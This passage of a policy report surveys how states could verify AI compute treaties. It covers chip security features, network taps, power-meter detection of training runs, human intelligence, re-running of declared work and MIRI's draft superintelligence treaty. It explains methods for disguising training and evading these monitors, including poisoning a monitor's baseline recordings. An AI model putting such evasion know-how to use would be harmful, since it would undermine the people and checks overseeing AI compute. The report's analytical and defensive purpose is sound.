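Baker and colleagues published their report in July 2025, the same month as the Oxford report, in which Harack and colleagues worked out one elaborate scheme. Baker and colleagues instead asked how many separate ways one state could have to catch another breaking an agreement, so that the failure of any one would matter less. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed 18 experts and looked for ways to cheat each method, but they did not build anything. RAND released the report as a working paper, before formal peer review.

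The report covers work that occupies thousands of AI chips for several months. Smaller jobs could go undetected within the margins of error, and monitoring them would require inspecting consumer hardware, since a hundred high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100 chips.

### Four ways to cheat

Suppose B has accepted rules on large-scale AI and has to declare its work. Baker and colleagues reduce the ways it could cheat to four:

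- B declares one computation and runs another.
- B declares its work honestly, but the work breaks a rule and B hopes that A will not notice.
- B runs undeclared work in a data centre that A knows about.
- B runs undeclared work on chips that A does not know about.

A has to guard against all four, because B will choose whichever is least likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that could cover all four without help from the other layers. One of their six layers is inside the chips, two use devices attached from outside, and three rely on people.

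### Security features inside the chip

The on-chip layer gives the closest view of the work, because the chip that runs a program also records it. It depends on secure boot, which lets a chip start only if its basic software carries an approved signature. That software would log each job and sign a certificate linking the result to the code and data that produced it. The chip could also number its certificates using a counter that nobody could turn back. If B handed over certificates 1 to 40 and 42, A would know that certificate 41 was missing.

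The software might still misclassify a job, for instance if B disguised a forbidden model's weights as ordinary output. Baker and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. Chips without the feature produce no certificates. The report suggests dealing with hidden data centres by using chips that slow down or stop unless they regularly receive a licence, but this would not affect older chips that B already had.

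A would look for tampering through random inspections and could take a few chips apart layer by layer to compare them with the agreed design. Parts of the system already exist. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced confidential computing for AI chips, and AISI has used the technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run safety tests confidentially.

The security record of such features is mixed at best. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found during 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers often cannot fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore think that the current and next generations of AI chips are unlikely to be robust enough.

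### Devices on the network

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Baker and colleagues sketch a design in which network taps, devices that copy some of this data, keep a random sample. As in the Oxford scheme, software in a jointly secured data centre reads the sample and gives A only its verdict.

A simpler device could record only how much data passed and when. In each training step, every chip works through its share of a batch of examples, then all the chips combine their results before the next batch. This should produce regular bursts of network traffic of similar size, because the model has the same number of weights at every step. Traffic from customers is less regular, since it depends on when they send requests and how long the answers are. Encryption hides what the chips exchange but not the size and timing of the bursts. The device could therefore give A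 a reason to suspect training without reading any weights, though it could not show which model B was training.

A tap's location determines what it can observe. A tap on the links between individual chips, which carry around a terabyte a second, would cover nearly everything, but engineers would have to redesign some of the most advanced parts of the machine. Taps between servers are easier to fit and handle about a tenth as much data, but they miss whatever the chips inside a server send each other. Even at that lower rate, a complete recording would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the taps would keep only samples.

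Seals, cameras and random inspections would protect the taps from tampering, much as they protect the equipment in the Oxford scheme. Inspectors would also look for cables that bypass the taps.

Network taps have reached the pilot stage. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, says the company is combining taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. It also describes a testbed at the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team of attackers controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. The paper is a company's account of its own field and gives no error rates.

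Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are more ambitious and further from being ready. They would combine a programmable tap with a tamper-proof enclosure, and could also stop the server from running forbidden work. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed the broader FlexHEG framework at an early design stage.

### Sensors on the power supply

A sensor on the power supply captures much less information than a network tap, but it is simpler. In the report, A uses it mainly to work out how long B's chips were running. A then re-runs samples of the declared work to confirm that it was real, and checks whether that work accounts for the running time.

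Suppose B runs 10,000 H100s for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares 8.64 × 10^24 operations. At 40% of the chips' peak speed, this work would take 6 million chip-hours, and A would ask about the other 1.2 million. At a third of peak speed, it would take the whole month. B could therefore write efficient code, claim it was less efficient, and use a sixth of its chip-hours for something else. According to Baker and colleagues, actual speeds range from below 1% to around 90% of the peak, depending on the work and the hardware. They suggest that A assume nearly the best achievable speed and, if necessary, help an honest B reach it.

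A can look at the pattern of power use as well as the total. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* why training has a recognisable rhythm. Thousands of chips draw a lot of power while they work through a batch, then roughly 30% less while they exchange results. The cycle takes about a second, so the meter picks up a steady beat. In a data centre that serves customers, requests join and leave the queue continually, so the power fluctuates without a fixed beat.

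The beat drifts, for example when one chip overheats and the others have to wait for it. A search at a single frequency would soon lose it, so Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method that sonar operators use to follow a moving source:

1. Divide five minutes of readings into overlapping stretches of 16 seconds.
2. For each stretch, measure how strongly the power varies at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second. The contrast of a frequency is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that stretch.
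3. Find the path from stretch to stretch that has the highest score, where

score = (sum of the contrasts along the path − number of frequency steps the path takes) ÷ number of stretches

A step is one-sixteenth of a cycle per second. Contrast is the natural logarithm of a beat's strength relative to the median, so a beat 7.4 times as strong as the median has a contrast of about 2. That beat scores 2 if its frequency stays the same, and about 1 if its frequency moves by one step between every pair of stretches. In the simulations, only 1% of the records without a large training run scored above roughly 0.9, so the software reports training when a score exceeds that level.

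The meter has to take at least two readings a second, and each reading can average over at most half a second. A meter that averaged over a whole second would blend the high and low parts of the cycle and largely erase the beat.

A would have to seal the meters and look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A large battery between the meter and the chips could also smooth out the beat, and data centres may install batteries for ordinary reasons. A could respond by metering the battery too, because a battery that smooths out the beat would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

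### What the 2026 tests found

Researchers published several tests of this idea in 2026. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used data that a chip reports about itself, such as its power and temperature. This needs no extra equipment, but the data passes through B's software, which could forge it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided that problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, for five seconds at a time. Training stood out mainly because the chip draws less power while it updates the weights than during the rest of the training step.

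Both of these studies taught software to recognise training from examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead used only recordings of the current during permitted work, also on one H200. The software raised an alarm whenever the current stopped resembling those recordings, so A did not have to guess how B might disguise its training.

| Test | What it measured | Training without disguise | Disguised training |
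|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings reported by nine types of chip | 98% accuracy overall | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Current into one H200, compared with declared work | At least 99.9% detected | At least 99.9% detected for five disguises |
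| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power use of a data centre | At least 96% of five-minute periods detected | 27% of five-minute periods detected for the best disguise, but 87% of runs within a day |

Gargiulo and Kulp had the most trouble with a disguise that trained a small add-on to a model, a little at a time, between stretches of ordinary inference. Their four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%. In the data-centre simulation, the most effective disguise was to vary how much data the chips processed before each update. This broke up the beat without slowing the chips, but the model learned less from each example. In a small experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, B needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, so it would get only about half as much training from its chips. The penalty could be different for a frontier model.

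False alarms will be harder to manage at scale. If an honest data centre triggers an alarm in 1% of five-minute periods, A will receive about three a day. Kimpson and colleagues reduced false alarms by combining a day's evidence, which gave a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per day-long run. Their single-chip monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, mostly idling. At that rate, separate monitors on 10,000 chips would raise more than 1,100 alarms an hour.

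Kimpson also found a serious weakness. A has to record B's permitted work to learn what it looks like, and B controls the chip during the recording. The monitor used about 28 minutes of recordings to set how unusual a signal had to be to trigger an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to those recordings, the monitor no longer detected the best-hidden training run at all. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. A would have to supervise the recordings and test the monitor with training hidden as well as anything B might try.

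These results are encouraging for cheap and simple sensors, but they come from single chips and a simulation. Kimpson's test used a model with 168 million parameters, which is tiny compared with frontier models. The tests are also not independent of the report, because Baker co-wrote the simulation study and Kulp co-wrote the study of the 17 models.

Baker and colleagues treat distinguishing training from inference as only a supplement to their six layers, since it does not show whether the training was allowed. The distinction may also become less useful, because developers increasingly use inference to produce training data. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that sensor readings from the two kinds of work may become more similar.

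### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A large violation needs people as well as chips. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. Builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants may also notice a secret data centre. The three human layers in the report depend on at least one of these people revealing something.

A **whistleblower programme** would need B's cooperation to work well, because B could watch its employees' computers and phones. Baker and colleagues suggest that B regularly send relevant staff to a building that A has secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so that B could not tell who had talked. An engineer could look through B's declaration on a supervised computer and tell A whether it matched their own work. If B sent impostors or left out the people who knew too much, any visitor could reveal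 it. Rewards might also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

**Interviews** could draw out information that people do not intend to reveal. Two engineers who have agreed on a false story may give different answers about who ran a job or when it finished. Well-prepared liars may still go undetected. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues recommend against developing them because governments could abuse them.

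**Intelligence agencies** can work without B's consent, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies. But intelligence agencies may be unable to show other states their evidence without exposing their sources. Countries with weaker agencies would have to trust those with stronger ones. Better security at AI data centres, which most verification schemes require, would also make it harder for A's spies to get into B's computers.

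All three could start sooner than the technical layers, since they need little new technology. But nobody knows how often they would catch a determined state. B could restrict the secret to a few loyal people and watch them closely, and that group could shrink as AI takes over more of the engineering.

### How much do six layers help?

The argument for having several layers is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose each of the six catches a given violation half the time, and their failures are independent. The chance that all six miss it is

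0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/64, or about 1.6%

Together, six mediocre methods would catch a violation by B about 98% of the time, so they could deter B as well as one excellent method that nobody knows how to build.

The calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. A company that secretly worked for B could defeat all three technical layers at once if it made the AI chips, the network taps, the power sensors and the computers that analyse the readings. The human layers could also fail together, because one small, loyal group could keep a secret from whistleblower programmes, interviewers and spies.

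| Illustrative case | Layers that still work | Chance of catching B |
|---|---|---|
| All six fail independently | 6 | 98.4% |
| One supplier has compromised the technical layers | 3 | 87.5% |
| B uses a small, loyal group that nobody can penetrate | 3 | 87.5% |
| Both | 0 | 0% |

If A thought there was a one-in-five chance that the supplier was compromised, and had no doubts about the human layers, its overall estimate would fall from 98% to about 96%. The chance that B gets away with it would more than double, from 1.6% to 3.8%.

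B can also choose a form of cheating that fewer layers cover. Taps and sensors in declared data centres cannot detect work at a hidden one. If B's hidden chips are too old to have locks and A has no record of where they went, only the human layers could detect the violation. A system that catches 98% of violations in declared data centres would then catch 87.5% of those in hidden ones, so B would build a hidden one.

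Baker and colleagues describe their layers as largely independent, and use different devices and suppliers to keep them so. They add that the layers can strengthen one another. B would need specialists to break the chips' security, and each specialist is another possible whistleblower, so the loyal group may have to grow to defeat the technical layers too. One of their interviewees estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

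More layers also mean more false alarms. If each of the six has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about an honest B, the chance of at least one is about 26%. Baker and colleagues would have A respond in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating the particular site or team, then requesting more intrusive checks. In an extreme case, A could demand that B switch off some of its chips during the investigation, so a false alarm could become expensive for an honest state.

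### The risk of abuse

Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could expose secrets, slow innovation, and concentrate information and power. Chips that need a licence to run are the clearest danger, because whoever issues the licences could shut them off. The report proposes a weaker version, in which B issues its own licences from a few known machines and A monitors them. A would learn which chips were running but could not stop them.

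Sensors carry a risk too, because a probe that takes millions of readings a second might reveal much more than whether B is training a model. Gargiulo and Kulp note that researchers have already used physical signals from computers to recover the design and weights of neural networks. The slower meters in the simulation study would probably be safer for B, since they need only a few readings a second and measure a whole facility.

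The restriction to large-scale computing would also protect universities with a few dozen chips and people with gaming computers from inspection. This protection will last only if states keep the threshold well above what ordinary users own, which will get harder as algorithms improve.

### What still has to be built

The report's list of research problems is long. The most important for each technical layer are:

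- **On-chip features:** software that can recognise disguised models and data, a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and secure components that chipmakers will actually adopt.
- **Network taps:** the taps themselves, secure clusters to analyse their recordings, and a method for showing that the traffic came only from the declared program.
- **Power sensors:** better predictions of how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use, tamper-proof enclosures, and tests that catch fake records of training.

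Several of these problems depend on one another. For example, a perfect power sensor would not help much if B could invent a training record that matched the sensor's readings.

The 2026 experiments made the most progress on the sensors, while the taps have only reached the pilot stage. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Naci Cankaya describes a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed that the first things to build were monitoring devices that fit into existing data centres and a secure cluster to check the declared work. But the participants were still deciding how to build small demonstrations, and Cankaya says the field lacks people and money. Almost no researchers in mainland China were working on verification for AI treaties.

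Baker and colleagues mention $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for hardware mechanisms in 2025. The total is less than the tens of millions in the most optimistic estimate that the Scientific Advisory Board reported, which also assumed two years of work. The 2026 results make that estimate more plausible for simple power meters, since the equipment already exists and works on a single chip. They are only weak evidence against the view of some experts that hardware could never do the job, since none of the tests involved an attack by a state.

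More money may come from governments. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing the development of automated AI. Baker and colleagues would spend it first on prototypes and pilots, then on attacks by the best available specialists, and only then on mass production. Monitoring every AI chip would take millions of devices, and if attackers found a flaw after installation, all of them could need replacing.

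## Verifying a limit on the size of training runs

To check a cap on training, A has to establish how much computing went into each of B's models, and then show that no other model used more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has published two detailed papers on how to do this. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart surveyed the available methods. A year later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a full draft treaty that relies on those methods. The treaty's cap is a thousand times lower than the 10^27 FLOP in the promise between A and B, which makes it much harder to verify.

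### How long a forbidden run takes

An H100 running at about 40% of its peak speed does around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, or 29 days on 100,000. A run at the 10^27 limit would take about 290 days on 100,000 chips, but the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could in principle finish it in about 17 days. How quickly A has to notice a violation therefore depends on how much of its hardware B could switch to a single run.

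### Three goals

Scher and Thiergart divide the problem into three goals. Each state has to know where the other's AI chips are, establish that those chips are not doing a large training run, and, if the two states also test each other's models, have proof that the other's test results are authentic. They have the United States and China in mind, and assume that either might spend billions of dollars on cheating. Having to disguise a run would not deter such a government if it made training only 20% more expensive, so they want checks that would make a forbidden run perhaps a hundred times slower.

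| Goal | Method | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Locate the chips | Register of chips, with inspections and counts | Under 1 year |
| Locate the chips | Chips that report their own location | 2–4 years |
| Rule out a large training run | Slow connections between groups of chips | Under 2 years |
| Rule out a large training run | Re-running samples of declared work | 1–5 years |
| Rule out a large training run | Chips that can only do inference | 1–4 years |
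| Rule out a large training run | A secure processor that watches each chip | 2–5 years |
| Authenticate an evaluation | Matching signed fingerprints of the model | 1–4 years |

These rough estimates date from late 2024 and assume that somebody does the work. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on governance features inside chips and still expected these features to take another two to five years.

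The simplest way to locate chips is for B to register each one. Inspectors then look for a random sample of the registered chips, and cameras and guarded exits stop anyone from removing them. Chips that report their own location would need fewer visits. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal and time its reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. B could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem closer only by copying the chip's secret key to another machine. Scher and Thiergart would track new chips from the factory, since fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones.

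### Accounting for chip time

Once A knows where the chips are, it can set aside those that could not contribute much to a large run. B then has to show that the remaining chips spent so much time on permitted work that too little time was left for a violation. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting.

The lower the cap, the more of B's computing time A has to account for. Suppose B has 100,000 H100s, which gives it 876 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 690 million chip-hours, so A can rule one out for that year by confirming that just over a fifth of the time went to other work. With a cap of 10^24, a forbidden run needs only about 690,000 chip-hours, so A would have to account for more than 99.9% of the year's chip-hours.

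Records are unlikely to be that exact. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run that B declares as 10^25 FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10^25. B could also exaggerate the repetition, or understate the efficiency of its code, to hide spare chip time. Compute accounting is therefore a reasonable way to check a high cap, but for a low one A also needs methods that make large training runs impractical.

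### Re-running a sample of the work

Accounting works only if B's declarations are true. A could test them by having a data centre that both sides trust repeat some of the declared work:

1. B divides its work into segments. For each segment of a training run, it keeps the weights at the start and end, the code and settings, and the data in the order in which the chips processed it.
2. B sends A a fingerprint of every record, so that it cannot change the records later.
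3. Only then do the two sides draw some of the segments at random.
4. The trusted data centre loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, repeats the work and compares the result with the final weights in B's record.
5. A learns whether they match, but does not see the weights, code or data.

Suppose A checks a share f of all segments, and n segments are false. Each false segment has a chance of 1 − f of escaping, so the chance that A catches at least one is

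1 − (1 − f)^n

If A checks 1% of the segments and B has spread a violation over 300 of them, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| False segments | A checks 1% | A checks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 30 | 26% | 96% |
| 300 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

Checks will usually miss a lie about a few segments, but a large training run cannot fit into so few. If each segment is an hour's work by 1,000 H100s, a run of 10^24 FLOP fills almost 700 segments, and checking 1% of all segments would catch it 99.9% of the time. The trusted data centre would need about 1% of the computing power that B used for the work. Repeating 1% of a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about a month.

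*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for monitoring training, applies similar reasoning to chips. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights it is using, and inspectors examine a random sample of chips. In the paper's example, inspectors sample enough chips to have a 90% chance of catching every large run within 30 days. The paper concludes that an organisation about the size of the IAEA could monitor runs of 10^25 FLOP or more. Smaller runs leave snapshots on fewer chips, so a cap of 10^24 FLOP would require more inspections.

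### What the detection formula assumes

The 95% figure depends on A recognising every false segment it re-runs. If A recognised only half of them, its chance of catching a violation spread over 300 segments would fall to 78%.

The draws also have to be independent. If A checks whole days instead of separate hours, and B's 300 false hours are consecutive, those hours fall on about 13 days. Checking 1% of days would then catch B only about 12% of the time. B must also be unable to predict the draws. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for verifying the training of scientific models, ensures this by taking its random numbers from something that does not exist until the developer has committed to its records, such as the next entry in a public ledger.

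Even a perfect draw covers only the work in B's records, so it cannot reveal a run on undeclared chips. It can also miss a forbidden run that B splits into small jobs, because every segment will pass if B declares each job correctly. A therefore also has to check where each job's starting weights came from, as in the Oxford scheme.

The results are also hard to compare because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. Nguyen and colleagues note that two complete training runs from different random starting weights never end with the same weights, even if both are honest. But re-running a short segment from a saved starting point gives almost the same result, so the verifier can accept small differences. In their experiments, the detection rate for invented segments roughly matched the formula, and the whole system rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. When they compared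 only statistics from the training process, without re-running anything, they could not tell invented runs from honest ones.

But their largest model had 500,000 parameters, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion. They also cite earlier work in which attackers produced false records that passed a similar check and took fewer resources to produce than honest training would have. Re-running is promising, but these results do not show that it would work on a frontier model or against a state.

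### Slowing the connections between chips

Scher and Thiergart think one of the most promising methods is to restrict how much data can pass between groups of chips. Groups training the same model have to exchange updates to its weights, while a group running inference can answer requests on its own and needs to transfer little more than the text of the requests and answers.

They illustrate this with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on groups of 128 H100s. Each group processed a batch of data every 6.2 seconds. A full set of updates takes up about 810 gigabytes, so each group would have to send about 131 gigabytes a second to share its updates for every batch. Sending text for inference takes at most about 85 kilobytes a second, 1.5 million times less.

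A cheater could narrow that gap. Scher and Thiergart assume that B compresses the updates a hundredfold and exchanges them a hundred times less often, which reduces the requirement to 13 megabytes a second. They therefore suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second (one megabit), which would still allow text to be sent but make the disguised run about a hundred times slower. They also consider another way to cheat, in which each group holds a few layers of one very large model and passes its intermediate results to the next group. Even with hundredfold compression, a run of this kind would process text about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta did.

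Inspectors could check the cables and networking equipment without reading any code. They would also have to guard against hidden radio links, perhaps by enclosing each group in a metal cage that blocks signals. The limit would also hinder honest operators. Loading Llama over such a slow connection would take 75 days, so the equipment would need a switch that allowed fast transfers every couple of days. Services that generate images or video might not work at all.

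### Proving that an evaluation is authentic

Suppose B reports that its model failed A's test of biological-weapons knowledge, as A hoped. A needs to know that the model B tested is the one it uses. During the test, a protected part of B's chips could compute and sign a fingerprint of the model's weights and the code that runs them. If the chips produce the same fingerprint once the model is in service, B is using the model it tested. A can connect that model to a declared training run by comparing its weights with the final weights in a record that has passed the re-running check.

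A model's fingerprint changes if even one of its weights changes, and developers often adjust a model between outside testing and release. B could keep a signed record of every change to show that the released model differs only slightly from the tested one. Scher and Thiergart say such records need more work before they are secure. Even a small change can matter, since fine-tuning may restore an ability that the test did not find.

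In 2024, confidential computing on the H100 worked only with a single chip. Llama 3.1 405B, at its usual precision, did not fit even on a server with eight H100s. The method was nearly ready in principle but could not yet handle the largest models.

Some checks are simpler. Inspectors can watch the evaluation, and if B offers the model to the public, A can repeat the questions later and compare the answers. Intelligence agencies might notice if B's economy or army seemed to be using much more capable AI, although secret use in AI research or hacking would be harder to detect. These checks don't show that the test measured the right thing, and in 2026 MIRI still thought AI abilities were ahead of evaluators' ability to test them.

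### When inspectors can replace technology

Many of these methods are years away. Scher and Thiergart remain hopeful because they think physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors can count chips that have no location tracking and read the code on chips that cannot securely prove what they are running. Access could be temporary if inspectors only supervised the recordings of permitted work that sensors such as Kimpson's rely on.

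This is convincing for counting chips and checking cables, because inspectors learn little that B needs to hide. Reading code would reveal more, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site for a time, with limited contact with their home country. The inspectors would still need proof that the code they had read was the code on the chips. Both sides would also still have to build the trusted data centre for re-running, because access cannot replace it. So a willing government could start some checks at once, but it would have to expose more than it would with better technology.

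### The draft agreement

Scher and colleagues drafted their agreement to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They believe superintelligence could cause human extinction and that researchers do not know how to make it safe, so they would halt progress towards it for as long as necessary, possibly decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement and appoint a technical body to run it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government is willing to sign such an agreement yet.

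The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs advance approval. The developer must hand over its code and data for review, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing, and the run may use only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs are unrestricted. Further training of existing models has a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

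Four of the eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* would ban training runs above a specific size, and the draft has the lowest cap. Of the other three, one sets the cap at 10^25 FLOP and two set it at 10^27. The largest known run was about 500 times larger than the draft would allow.

Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility. The state would register the chips, update the register at least every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Broken chips would still count until inspectors had certified their destruction. Inside the facilities, the technical body could use inspectors, cameras and sensors, limit connections, and re-run computations. If these measures did not give enough assurance, the chips would have to be switched off.

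Two provisions affect how far the parties could trust the results. A surprise inspection of a suspicious site needs the agreement of the executive council, which initially consists of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft also permits cyberattacks and military strikes as a last resort against a state trying to build superintelligence, so a false alarm could lead to an attack.

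### What sixteen chips can do

The largest cluster allowed to go unregistered contains the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, it would need almost five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate two years because they assume that the chips run at half their peak speed and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. A cheater could do the same, so two years is the safer estimate.

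| Threshold in the draft | At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip | At the draft's faster speed |
|---|---|---|
| Approval needed (10^22 FLOP) | 18 days | 7 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model (10^23 FLOP) | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| Ban on training (10^24 FLOP) | 5 years | 2 years |

The cap on further training is much weaker than the main cap. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. A developer could take one of these and exceed the cap in ten weeks on a cluster too small to require registration. To make this take two years, states would have to register any cluster larger than one or two H100s.

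### Training split across small sites

A developer could also combine several unregistered clusters. The draft forbids this by counting machines that work on the same job as one cluster, but inspectors would still have to find the machines.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculated what such a developer could achieve. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of the changes to their copies, average them and continue training. Rahman assumed an ordinary home internet connection of 100 megabits a second, no more than 16 H100 equivalents at each site, and a time limit of two years. The last column below shows how much well-organised training in a single data centre would be needed to produce an equally good model.

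| Size of the split run | Sites | Cost of hardware | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

A small company could therefore exceed the draft's cap with computers in two rooms. Larger runs become inefficient because the copies of the model diverge and each site has too little memory for a model of the ideal size. These results come from a simulation that extrapolates beyond the scale of the published experiments it is based on. Rahman works at MIRI, the institute that wrote the draft.

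The draft measures a cluster by its speed but not its memory. A developer can exploit this by buying older chips that are slow but have plenty of memory, which lets each site hold a larger model. Rahman would therefore require registration above a certain amount of memory as well. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers the same remedy and lists others in case it is not enough. States could lower the limit on unregistered clusters, which would make monitoring more intrusive, or ask internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, which a skilled cheater might disguise.

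*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a broader objection from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computers. Rahman's figures support this objection much more for a cap of 10^24 than for a high cap. Someone trying to reach even 10^26 in secret would have to buy, house and maintain machines at thousands of sites without anyone talking.

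### Better algorithms and more inference

Better training methods weaken any fixed cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's largest run in less than six years. Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but only for 30 days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change.

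A developer may also be able to get around the cap through inference, by having an existing model attempt millions of problems, keeping the best solutions and training a model on them. The draft's definition of a training run covers only computing that adjusts a model's weights, so generating the solutions does not seem to count towards the cap. If 10,000 registered H100s generated solutions for a year at half the speed they would reach in training, they would do about 6 × 10^25 operations, or sixty times the cap, while the training that followed could stay below it. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that slow connections between groups of chips would not prevent this either, because each group can generate solutions by itself.

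Models can also help to design better training methods. Scher and colleagues say it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous research. They were not very worried about such research in August 2025, when existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up progress much. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this assumption no longer holds.

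Monitoring inference would require A to know about every copy of a model and what each one was doing. Scher and Thiergart think the best hope is to keep the weights in a few closely guarded data centres. That could work for a new model whose developer has kept the weights secret, but it is too late for models that people have already downloaded.

### Checking a ban on research

The draft would also restrict research, to stop algorithms from improving. The restrictions would cover research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training across many sites, and more advanced AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. The technical body would decide which restricted projects to ban and which to allow under supervision.

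To verify this, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers could get asylum. Inspectors at approved training runs would also look for unfamiliar techniques, which would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because there are few experts. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

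Research is far harder to check than chips. A chip has a serial number and comes from one of a few factories, while a better algorithm may fit on a laptop or in somebody's head. No procedure comparable to re-running a computation can show that mathematicians did not have a particular idea. The ban's boundary would also cause disputes, since a more efficient way to train a medical model might work just as well for a general one. Scher and colleagues concede that intelligence agencies could miss a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware.

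A ban could still slow research without catching every violation. Most scientists obey the law, and those who broke it would lose funding, colleagues and the chance to publish. Developers usually need many chips to find out whether a new idea works at scale, so the limits on hardware would help too. But A also wants to know whether B's government is supporting a secret laboratory, and under the draft its only evidence would be testimony and intelligence reports. B could save up better algorithms for years and then leave the agreement with a large head start.

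This becomes harder still as AI models do more of the research, because A will have fewer people to question and will have to look for the forbidden work among the inference that B's data centres are allowed to run.

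## Finding undeclared data centres

Inspectors could verify every computation in B's declared data centres and still miss a violation, because B might train the forbidden model elsewhere. In July 2026 Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, published *How to Catch a GPU*, which examines how verification is affected as the compute needed for a violation falls. They conclude that the search for hidden data centres is the first part of verification to fail.

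### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under monitoring. That gives the parties three tasks:

- keep the monitored chips within the rules;
- bring every new chip under monitoring;
- find the chips that are already hidden.

Eight proposals include fifteen kinds of policy to keep monitored chips within the rules, eleven to bring new chips under monitoring, and eight to help find hidden chips. These totals depend on how one groups the policies. The gap is clearer in the individual proposals, since two of the four that would ban training above a fixed size include no method of finding hidden sites.

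### Chips that inspectors can follow

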